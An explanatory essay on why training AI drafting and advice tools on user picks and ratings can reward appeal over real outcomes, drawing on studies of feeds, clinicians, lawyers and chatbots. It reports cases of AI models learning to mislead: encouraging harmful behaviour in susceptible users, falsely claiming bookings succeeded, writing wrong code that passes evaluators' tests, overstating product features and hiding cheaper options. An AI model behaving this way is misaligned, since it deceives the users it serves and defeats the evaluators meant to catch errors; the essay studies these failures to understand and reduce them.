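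In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine newer models a summary of the earlier work behind each of 11,683 published papers and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were about connecting separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Individual proposals could still look excellent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher than the human researchers for identifying a specific obstacle, and its ideas contained less boilerplate, although another language model assigned these scores. A reviewer who read only one proposal would have little reason to notice the pattern across all of them. Nobody carried out the models' ideas, so the study can't show whether this pattern leads to worse results.

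Other comparisons use rougher measures of success. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), AI-generated ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords that marked the following year's research frontier, while human papers building on the same work covered 36.5%. But an idea can be valuable even if the field ignores it for a year. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) reports that articles from two leading economics journals beat AI-written papers in about 83% of comparisons judged by language models. It also notes that a brilliant idea can lose to a mediocre one if it is poorly executed, so that figure doesn't measure the quality of ideas alone. None of these studies repeats the random assignment of ideas to human researchers or shows whether reviewers overrate current models' ideas as much as they overrated the 2024 model's.

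### Feeds also prompt action

One objection is that the distinction between feeds and generators is less sharp than this. People buy things because of what they see in a feed, and the experiment on X suggests that a feed can change political opinions, which could affect how people vote. For an advertisement, nearly all the value to the reader is in $o$, as it is for a draft email. But many proposals have very little $o$, because people ask an AI system for a travel plan or a business idea out of curiosity and never do anything with it.

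This is largely right. The size of $o$ relative to $e$ varies within each kind of system, and a feed of product recommendations may be more like a shopping assistant than a feed of comedy clips is. People also act on more AI advice than they might expect to. Sharma and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) whose title says that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that it does not improve their well-being.

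People can still usually trace an outcome to an AI proposal more easily than to an item in a feed. A support agent who pastes a draft into an email and receives an angry answer knows which draft was at fault. Someone who regrets buying a mattress may blame the manufacturer and forget which post recommended it. A feed may influence a voter gradually over thousands of posts, so that no single one seems responsible. Long conversations with an AI assistant can resemble a feed in this respect. In the surveillance cases, users typically exchanged dozens of messages with Claude, and few could say which reply had convinced them.

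Harm to people other than the user is especially hard to trace. Sharma and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2025), which found that people became less willing to repair a real conflict after discussing it with a flattering AI model. The other person in the conflict suffers part of the harm but never rates the conversation. The user may never learn about the harm, because they don't see what would have happened if they had apologized.

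### When failures are visible

Acting on proposals therefore gives people some protection that feeds usually lack, but only against certain errors. Training could then concentrate the harm in the others. Suppose a support reply can overstate two things: how much money the guest will get, $a_1$, and how certain it is that nothing more is due, $a_2$. False promises are visible failures, and wrongful refusals are invisible. Let the value of a reply be $B - a_1^2 - a_2^2$, and let the agent's bias towards each kind of overstatement be $k_1$ and $k_2$. A generator trained on the agent's picks will choose $a_1 = k_1/2$ and $a_2 = k_2/2$, which reduces the value by

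$$\frac{k_1^2 + k_2^2}{4}$$

If both biases are 3, the loss is 4.5. Once enough guests have complained about missing refunds, the agent may learn to ignore confident promises. If $k_1$ falls to zero and the generator is retrained on the new picks, the loss falls to 2.25. All of the remaining loss comes from wrongful refusals, which the agent never hears about. The agent may also start to trust the drafts more, because the obvious errors have gone. If this raises $k_2$ from 3 to 4, the loss goes back up to 4 and most of the benefit of learning disappears, even though the tool would seem far more reliable to the agent.

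This model assumes that the agent learns nothing about refusals from bad experiences with promises. A more thoughtful agent might become sceptical of all confident claims, and then visible failures would help to reduce invisible ones. The Claude study can't show which kind of agent is more common, because it did not follow people from one conversation to the next.

Acting on proposals should limit divergence when the person who picked a proposal can see that it failed, as a programmer often can when code doesn't run. It should do little when the error comes from a mistaken belief, because a person who still holds the belief has no reason to regret the pick. In customer support, repeated training on agents' picks should make false promises rarer while wrongful refusals persist. A company could check this by having someone who knows the policy review a random sample of closed cases, including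 those without complaints.

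## Who picks, how carefully, and what a mistake costs

Many of the people who choose among serious proposals are professionals, who have more reason to think about each pick than someone scrolling through videos. A support agent who knows the refund policy well, for example, can spot a wrongful refusal before any guest reads it. This is one of the main reasons to hope that proposal generators will do better than feeds.

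This hope conflates expertise, attention and stakes. Expertise is the ability to tell good options from bad ones, attention is how much of that ability a person uses on a pick, and stakes are what the person loses by picking badly. A patient reading about their own treatment has a lot at stake and concentrates hard, but may not know enough to judge the advice. A radiologist at the end of a long shift knows enough but may have little attention left, rather like the user in the two-selves model when acting on impulse.

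Attention can matter a great deal. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 21 programmers who used GitHub's coding assistant Copilot and then labelled what they had been doing at each of 1,096 suggestions. A model correctly predicted whether a programmer would accept a suggestion 62% of the time without these labels and 84% with them. Some of that gain may come from programmers labelling their activity after they knew what they had decided, but the result suggests that acceptance depends on the programmer's state of mind as well as on the code.

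### When checking pays

Let $q$ be the probability that a proposal contains a serious error, $L$ the loss if the user accepts the error, and $c$ the cost of checking. If a check always finds the error, it is worth checking when

$$qL > c$$

Suppose a missed error loses the user 100 units and a check takes 1 unit of effort, measured on the same scale. Checking then breaks even at an error rate of 1%. A user who expects errors in 2% of proposals should check, because each check avoids an average loss of 2. At an error rate of 0.5%, each check avoids an average loss of only 0.5, so the user should stop checking.

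Expertise lowers $c$, because an expert needs less time to find a mistake. Tiredness or a long queue of cases raises $c$. Higher stakes raise $L$, but only the part of the loss that the user cares about affects the decision.

For 10,000 proposals, the rule gives these results:

| Error rate | Does the user check? | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Cost of checks and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
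| 2% | Yes | 200 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.5% | No | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

The user is better off with the more accurate generator and is right to stop checking. But a more accurate generator can leave the developer with a weaker signal for training it. The first log contains 200 rejections to learn from, while the second contains only acceptances, including 50 errors recorded as good picks.

If further training then made errors more common, the user should start checking again once the rate passed 1%. But a user who never checks would notice the change only through visible failures. If the errors were wrongful refusals that guests never disputed, the rate could rise well above 1% while every pick in the log remained positive.

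Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a similar rule for someone who can either accept an AI system's answer or work out their own. Suppose that a correct answer earns $\gamma$, a wrong one costs $\beta$, and working it out takes effort worth $\lambda$. If $P_{AI}$ and $P_H$ are the chances that the system and the person are right, the person does best to accept the system's answer when

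$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma + \beta = 10$, someone who would be right 84% of the time on their own should still accept an AI answer with a 75% chance of being right. If $\gamma + \beta$ were 100, they should accept the AI's answer only if it was at most one percentage point less likely to be right than their own. People can therefore rely too much on AI without being irrational or misinformed, simply because thinking takes effort.

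### Training that targets susceptible users

Even if most users choose carefully, a generator may learn to treat the others differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

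In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use. Some users were "gameable", meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. Their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour and give the rest appropriate advice. The result did not depend on telling the model that the gameable users were gullible.

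The earlier refund example shows why targeting matters. A generator trained on someone with bias $k$ chooses appeal $a = k/2$, which reduces value by $k^2/4$. Suppose 2% of users have $k = 4$ and the rest have $k = 0$. A generator that writes one version for everyone responds to the average bias of 0.08, so it adds almost no appeal and each user loses only 0.0016. If it can recognize the susceptible 2%, it gives them $a = 2$, and each of them loses 4. The average loss is then 0.08 per user, fifty times as much, although nobody has become more susceptible. A developer who looked only at average results could easily miss this, because 98% of users would receive good replies.

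In the experiments, ordinary evaluations failed to detect the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original model on tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding standard safety examples reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data.

Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it had an unwanted effect in a setting where the chatbot's booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Ordinary training had taught the chatbot to claim the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying and tried to talk users out of their trips, which was harder to detect.

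Every user in these experiments was simulated, which weakens the evidence. The researchers acknowledge that one of their other settings was unrealistic, and they did not measure how many real people would reward harmful advice. The experiments do show that a simple training method can find such users if they exist and leave recognizable clues.

Paid annotators offer some protection here, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can exploit weaknesses that annotators share, but not those of one individual. A professional who uses an assistant every day loses that protection, because their questions and earlier messages may reveal which claims they tend not to check.

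### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined these shared weaknesses in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to judge whether the results were correct. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, and could write tests and run the code. The researchers paid more for correct judgements. For programs, a confident correct judgement earned \$9 and a confident wrong one \$1.

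After training, evaluators approved more of the output, although it was hardly more correct. They also approved many more wrong answers:

| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

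Carelessness doesn't explain the change. The readers used their full three minutes before and after the model's training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

The programming result is especially relevant to the checking rule. Evaluators in a pilot had written about two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. After training, some of the model's wrong programs passed every test that evaluators wrote, which made the easiest check less useful. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, which pushed evaluators towards relying on tests.

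Later work has seriously weakened the result for questions. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut each story to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), from an average of about 5,000. In about 87% of examples, the remaining text was not enough to identify the correct answer, according to a check with the language model GPT-4o. The reward model was not given the story at all. The model being trained therefore could not learn to answer correctly and could raise its score only by sounding right.

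When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training with the general reward model. They then kept the other changes but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the predicted reward rose. Carroll had also co-led the study with simulated users, so the critique does not come from someone who doubts that training on feedback can cause manipulation.

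Wen's team responded in a section of *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that real evaluators also lack time to check long documents, and that many developers still have to shorten their training text. This fairly describes some supervision, but the original paper presented its setup as ordinary practice without mentioning the missing text.

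The evidence for the programming result is stronger. The training code cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not rerun that experiment or repeat either study with human evaluators. The result still depends on ten students and a small, old model.

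These experiments suggest that training misleads evaluators mainly when it is easier to look right than to be right. Training increases appeal instead of quality when the model can't improve quality further or the evaluator can't see the improvement. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

### Doctors and lawyers with flawed advice

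A more direct way to test expertise is to give professionals advice that contains mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

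Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the flawed advice affected only the three cases that contained errors, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

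*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made decisions much less accurate than they were without AI. Correct advice made an accurate decision far more likely. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, as the checking rule predicts.

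Greater expertise helps, but not enough to make bad advice harmless. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that readers rated correctly was as follows:

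| Reader's experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the groups performed almost equally well. The experts did better only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the experts erred more than half the time. Suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, so checking nearly every one would probably have been worthwhile, but the readers had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. The checking rule uses the error rate a person expects, and a run of correct suggestions can make that estimate far too low.

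The people who gain most from AI advice may also be the least able to check it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that suggestions from language models improved less experienced doctors' diagnoses of rare blood diseases, but not specialists' diagnoses. Biased suggestions removed much of that improvement. If a hospital gave such a tool to the doctors it helped most, a developer who trained a model on their picks would be relying on the weaker judges.

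Lawyers can check AI output much more easily, at least for citations. They can look up whether a case exists in a few minutes, and a court can punish them for citing an invented one. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that in April the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned an attorney whose briefs cited numerous cases that did not exist. The researcher Damien Charlotin has documented around 1,400 cases worldwide in which AI errors reached a court filing, according to LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are*. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without error, so that count can't be used to work out what share of lawyers fail to check. But it shows that experts with a lot at stake don't always make even a quick check.

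Knowing the penalty may not be enough either. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed law students in India and found that 81.6% knew that submitting invented cases could lead to consequences for contempt of court, but 71.1% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. The study also tested three AI assistants on 60 contract law problems. Meta AI, which rated its confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average, made high-confidence errors on 31.7% of the problems, compared with 6.7% for ChatGPT. A lawyer who judged the risk of error by how confident an answer sounded would check far too little.

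### Whether higher stakes help

Experiments can separate the effect of stakes from that of expertise by raising the stakes for only some people. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) did this by paying participants for accuracy. In one experiment, people with money at stake asked for AI advice less often and gave more correct answers when advice was available. In another, which paid for each question separately, stakes made people more willing to admit that they didn't know, with or without AI, but the availability of advice still nearly eliminated such admissions.

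How an employer rewards care also matters. Holstein and colleagues asked 180 people to identify 30 distorted images with help from an AI system that displayed its confidence. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if they chose to work out the answer themselves. For a third group, the bonus for independent work was 6 pence and applied only when the system's confidence was low. The maximum payment was £1.80 in every group.

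The targeted bonus reduced overreliance on the AI and improved the combined results of people and AI. The bonus for every image encouraged participants to pursue the reward at the expense of accuracy. An employer who simply rewards staff for overriding AI could therefore get more overrides without better decisions. The participants were members of the public doing a small task for small sums, so the result may not apply to surgeons or lawyers, but the principle of paying for effort where it is most useful probably does.

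### Reasons, tests and compulsory review

The evidence so far may be too pessimistic about professional work, because most experiments give one person limited time and a single piece of advice. A professional can usually ask for reasons, compare several options or run a test. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented or unsupported statements in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical language model. According to the paper, doctors working with the model usually caught these errors, and the combination produced fewer errors overall and assessments that evaluators preferred. The trial is good evidence that expert review can work, although the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports and so excludes any errors they missed.

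Asking an AI for its reasons has given mixed results. AMIE corrected itself when the cardiologists questioned an invented statement. But the medical education review found that explanations do not consistently reduce excessive trust and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Experts can verify the answer to a specific question, but a general explanation may just be more text written to persuade. The reviewers who overrated AI research ideas had read detailed proposals, but they couldn't check the claims without running the experiments.

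Comparing sources can reduce the effort of checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors trained in using AI. As in the earlier trial, three of six recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on its average accuracy rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors without these aids (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light showed them where a closer look was most likely to find an error. It would be much less useful for mistakes that all the models share.

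Tests take even less work, because a programmer can write one once and run it on every later version. The experiment with student programmers suggests that developers should keep some tests out of training and vary them, or a generator may learn to pass only the usual ones. Automated checks also need access to the facts. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found that AI systems are getting better at checking legal citations, but that lack of access to published opinions limits what they can verify. A person without a lawyer has the same problem, and may be unable to do a check that takes a law firm minutes.

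Organizations can also require checks that no individual would choose to make. If each check costs 1 and the error rate is 2%, finding an error costs 50 on average. At an error rate of 0.5%, it costs 200. An agent who stands to lose 100 from an error has no reason to spend 200 finding it. But if the company can use that one example to prevent ten similar errors, it saves 1,000. A random audit is therefore worthwhile for the company even after its staff have sensibly stopped checking, and it gives the developer some of the rejections missing from the log.

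Adding a second reviewer is less reliable than it sounds. If 2% of proposals contain an error and the first reviewer catches 80% of those errors, only about 0.4% of the proposals that reach the second reviewer contain one. If a missed error loses 100 and a check costs 1, checking prevents an average loss of at most 0.4 per proposal, so the second reviewer has no reason to look. An employer has to require the second check and occasionally test it, for example by inserting known errors.

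### What the checking rule predicts

Expertise should protect people to the extent that checking a proposal takes less work than producing it. Suppose that a proposal has a 5% chance of error, an error costs $100, and doing the work oneself costs $10 in time. Accepting the proposal unchecked costs $5 on average. If a check costs $1, then checking and redoing the faulty 5% costs $1.50 on average, so an expert should check. If a check costs $8, the total rises to $8.50, and even a perfectly rational expert should accept the proposal unchecked. Citations and code with good tests are closer to the first case. A long strategic analysis may be closer to the second, because an expert often has to redo much of the reasoning to find a subtle mistake.

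High stakes make experts check more carefully, but they also make each missed error more costly. If an error costs 10,000 instead of 100, the expert should check even at a cost of 8. But if the check misses one error in ten, the expected loss that remains after checking rises from 0.5 to 50 per proposal. Repeating the same check may not help much, because training on experts' picks favours the errors that their usual checks miss. Divergence among professionals is therefore most likely where the work is hard to verify and the generator has learned what they look for.

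## How long the outcome takes and whether it reaches training

An error that gets past a professional's usual checks may still be discovered later. A support agent might approve a wrongful refusal, and two weeks later the guest wins a complaint against the company. The developer can train on that result only if it happens before the next update, someone records it, and the record can be traced to the reply that caused it. Slow results often fail all three conditions at once, so the conditions are easy to confuse, but each can also fail alone.

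### Delay, recording and tracing

| Result | When it occurs | Does anyone record it? | Does it lead back to one option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A video turns out to be dull | Within a minute | Yes, as short watch time | Yes |
| A feed slowly makes someone unhappy | Months or years | Rarely | Hardly ever |
| Accepted code does not run | Minutes | Often | Usually |
| A reply promises a refund that never comes | Days or weeks | If the guest complains | Yes, if the company keeps the draft |
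| A reply wrongly refuses a refund | Days | Almost never | Yes, if the company keeps the draft |
| A research plan fails | Months or years | Sometimes, but seldom in the developer's log | Partly, since execution matters too |

A feed's clicks happen quickly, are easy to trace and get recorded, while its effects on well-being are slow, hard to trace and rarely recorded. The outcomes of proposals are more varied. The wrongful refusal happens soon after the proposal, and the company could easily trace it because the draft is in the case file. But nobody records that the refusal was wrong, so the developer learns no more about it than about a harm that takes ten years to appear.

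Long-term effects of feeds are also hard to measure because they are rare. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, studied about 2 million people who seldom visited a very large recommendation platform. After five months, only 2.3% had become frequent visitors. Over a longer period, the median time for this change was 14 weeks. To test whether a new ranking raised the share from 2.3% to 2.4%, a platform using a standard statistical test would need roughly 360,000 users in each group and five months. It could run such a test for a few rankings but not for each video.

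Spotify has the same problem with podcasts. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes a listener who finds a show through a search and is still listening sixty days later. The credit could go to the search result, later reminders on the home page, or a playlist that came before the search. Different teams run these parts of the app, and each usually optimizes its own immediate results.

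Random assignment avoids part of this difficulty. If a company randomly gives half its users a new ranking, it can attribute any later difference between the two groups to the ranking, but not to a particular item. It can test a proposal generator the same way. The developer can use the result to decide whether to keep the new version, but it gives much less guidance on which proposals to reward.

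### How much tracing is enough

Suppose that a generator earns a reward of 1 for each accepted proposal. Overselling a proposal raises the chance of acceptance by 0.2 and the chance of a later failure by 0.1. Each failure that the developer traces back costs the proposal 5. If the developer traces a share $t$ of failures, overselling changes the expected reward by

$$0.2 - 0.1 \times 5 \times t = 0.2 - 0.5\,t$$

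This is positive until $t$ reaches 0.4, so the developer must trace at least 40% of failures to eliminate the gain from overselling. At 20%, overselling still gains 0.1 per proposal, and training will encourage it. If the developer traces every failure, overselling loses 0.3 per proposal. The same penalty can therefore have opposite effects in two companies that keep different records.

Delay lowers $t$. A developer might eventually trace 80% of failures, but if half of those arrive after the training data closes, $t$ is 0.4 and overselling breaks even. Waiting longer would catch more failures, but the model would then learn from older proposals.

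Another remedy is to raise the penalty. With a penalty of 10 instead of 5, the developer needs to trace only 20% of failures. A developer who knows $t$ can divide the intended penalty by it. With 20% tracing, a penalty of 25 has the same average effect as a penalty of 5 with complete tracing. But training becomes noisier, because a few traced failures have a very large influence, and a failure blamed on the wrong proposal does more damage.

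The adjustment also assumes that the traced failures resemble the untraced ones. Suppose a support company traces 80% of its false promises and none of its wrongful refusals. If the two are equally common, it traces 40% of failures overall. But a larger penalty discourages only the false promises, because the company never applies it to a wrongful refusal.

### Early signs of a slow result

A developer can try to predict a slow result from what has already happened instead of waiting for it. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such case. A member may watch a few minutes of a show on the first day and take several weeks to finish it. If Netflix waited that long, its recommender would become out of date and would be particularly bad at recommending new shows. So the company predicts the missing responses, such as whether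 the member will finish the show or give it a thumbs-up, and computes the reward from both observed and predicted responses. The predictions improve as the member does more on the service.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to the choice between a reward that arrives weeks late and an early signal that reflects it imperfectly. Its model predicts the delayed reward from all the information available so far.

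Spotify's version is simple enough to write out. For a show that a listener has never tried, Maystre and colleagues compute

$$\text{score} = P(\text{listener tries the show}) \times (1 + \text{expected return days})$$

where the return days are those on which the listener comes back to the show in the following 59 days. Suppose a listener has a 10% chance of trying a celebrity interview and would return to it on one day, and a 6% chance of trying a history series and would return on five. An ordinary ranker recommends the interview. The long-term score is 0.2 for the interview and 0.36 for the series, so Spotify recommends the series.

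The company first tested this on a single recommendation on its home page. For 63% of users, the methods in the test did not all choose the same show. Among those users, the long-term method led fewer people to try the recommended show, but over sixty days they listened to it for 81% more minutes on average and on 32% more days. The median also rose by over 80%, so a few devoted listeners do not explain the result.

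Listening to one show can replace listening to another, so a second test, which measured total podcast listening, is more informative. For nine weeks, Spotify used the new score to order a row of podcast suggestions. By the eighth week, the total was 1.7% higher than in the control group. The effect took many weeks to develop, and Maystre and colleagues warn that an early measurement could badly underestimate it.

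The method works because it uses a narrower outcome, whether someone returned to a particular show. This is much easier to connect to the recommendation that introduced the show than whether they still subscribe after sixty days, which depends on everything they did in the app. The drawback is that Spotify optimizes a form of engagement, and the number of times people return to a podcast doesn't show how much it is worth to them.

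### What goes wrong with substitutes

An early signal can predict a good outcome without causing it. In medicine, researchers sometimes judge a drug by its effect on blood pressure because waiting for enough heart attacks to compare would take too long. This fails if the drug lowers blood pressure but harms the heart in some other way. Similarly, people who finish many shows may be more likely to keep a subscription, but a recommender could raise the number of finished shows by suggesting shorter ones, with no benefit to anyone.

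Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour, such as watching a wider variety of content, that predicted which people, among those who visited equally often, would visit more often five months later. They then rewarded a recommender for encouraging that behaviour. They report that in live experiments this improved long-term user experience, meaning that people visited more, which they acknowledge is only one aspect of a good experience.

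Pan and colleagues report that Netflix often saw a better model earn a higher proxy reward but show no improvement, or a decline, in live measures of long-term satisfaction. Over-optimizing a reward model produces the same pattern. Netflix responds by revising the proxy and testing again, which it can do only because it also has a slower measure to compare the proxy with.

A substitute measure can give too much credit to the system that uses it, as happened at YouTube. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a ranker that estimates how much satisfaction follows if a user clicks on a video, then subtracts how much would follow if the user left the page without clicking. The subtraction matters because someone who leaves may well return through the home page and find something good there. When the researchers removed it, satisfaction from the page's own recommendations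 rose by 0.2% but the platform's total fell by 0.46%, so a team that measured only its own page would have kept the worse version.

The complete ranker brought small gains. The first version improved the main measure by 0.21% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%), and a better model of clicking added 0.66%. YouTube calls this measure long-term satisfaction, but the experiments lasted about a week, so they can't show whether users were more satisfied a year later.

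Kleinberg and colleagues proposed surveys as a check on engagement, and surveys can also check these substitutes. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) suggests looking for users who regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost control of it.

Developers of proposal generators could also use early signs to predict slow outcomes. One sign is whether accepted code is still there a month later, and a pilot experiment might predict whether a research plan will succeed. But developers need past cases with known outcomes to learn what these signs mean. Spotify trained its model on people who had discovered a show more than sixty days earlier and whose later listening it had recorded. If nobody records how research plans turn out, developers can't learn to predict their success from early signs.

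### Ratings before and after a simulated outcome

When no record of the outcome exists, a developer can try to simulate the outcome. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to simulate what happens after a customer takes a chatbot's advice, and asked for a rating only after the simulation. They call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

The difference from an ordinary rating lies in whose beliefs the evaluator relies on. Let $s$ be the true state of the world, such as which televisions have 8K resolution. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, which determines what they buy, and let $U(s,z)$ be how well things then turn out on average. A customer who gives a rating straight away has to forecast this, and a customer who rates in hindsight does not:

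$$V_{\text{foresight}} = E_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[U(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = E_{s \sim w}\,[U(s,z)]$$

In the first expression, $s$ comes from the customer's beliefs, $b$, which depend on what the chatbot said. In the second, $s$ comes from the simulator's beliefs, $w$, which do not, because the developer can keep the conversation out of the simulator's instructions.

Suppose a chatbot claims that a 4K television has 8K resolution, and the customer is 90% sure the claim is true. A suitable television is worth 1 to the customer and an unsuitable one −1. The customer's forecast is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so the chatbot gets a good rating. A simulator with the product details shows the customer opening the box and finding a 4K set, which is worth −1. The foresight value contains the forecast $\hat o$, which an appealing proposal inflates. The hindsight value replaces that forecast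 with an estimate of the actual outcome $o$.

Liang and colleagues also prove that a long enough simulation comes close to the full outcome. If each step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, and the reward at any step can vary by at most $R$, then stopping after $N$ steps changes the comparison between two pieces of advice by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1} R}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = 2$, this limit is 6.3 after ten steps and 0.09 after fifty. A short simulation is therefore enough to judge a television purchase, but it could miss most of what matters about a plan whose benefits come late.

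### What hindsight changed

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each setting, a chatbot could see the features of three options and a customer could not. The customer had one essential requirement and sometimes also wanted a low price. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for each task and used them to train small Llama models. A larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, played the customers, judged the conversations and simulated the outcomes.

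True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase lacked the essential feature. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scored 1. Satisfaction was also on a scale from −1 to 1.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training on the shopping task while true utility fell. One model finished with a satisfaction score of 0.97 and a utility of −0.71. That utility means at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed, and that customers would have done better on average to buy nothing. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction rose to 0.41 and utility to 0.18. The results for restaurants and courses followed the same pattern.

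That model was trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Training directly on the preference pairs did less harm, with a utility of −0.51, and satisfaction was nearly as high. The dishonesty also appeared outside shopping. On a test of whether models can recognize invented answers, the shopping model trained on immediate feedback scored 50%, compared with 57% for the original model and 58% for the one trained with hindsight.

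Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with the help of one of two chatbots. Participants rated the service after deciding what, if anything, to buy. Buyers then learned whether their item met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers based the regret rate on those choices.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
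|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so a company that compared these chatbots by customers' ratings at the end of each conversation would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

This is the clearest experimental case of divergence in a proposal generator, but it is artificial. Simulated customers gave all the ratings used in training. In a comparison with people, they chose the same chatbot as the majority in all ten scenarios and took the same action 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to show close agreement on the choice of chatbot, because a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match all ten about one time in twenty. The 200 human participants had imaginary requirements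 and made imaginary purchases, and none of them lost money.

The method also depends on the simulator. Utility was 0.18 when the large model simulated the outcomes and 0.12 when a small one did, so the simulator does not have to be very good for this task. But the simulator had a list of product features to consult, and no such list exists for whether a couple should separate or whether a research idea will work.

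Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes are harmless in one respect, because the chatbot can't influence them by what it says. This is true within a single conversation, but over many rounds of training a generator could still learn which kinds of proposal the simulator overrates. If a simulator wrongly assumed that guests are always content with a refusal, training would favour refusals even if the generator persuaded no one.

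One of the paper's examples shows how a gap in the simulation can reappear in the advice. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended one for \$950 and said it was the only suitable option, although another for \$770 also had adjustable racks. The customer got the right feature but a utility of 0.81 instead of 1. In training, the simulated customers had seen only the item they bought, so hindsight exposed false claims about features but not the concealment of a cheaper option.

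### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

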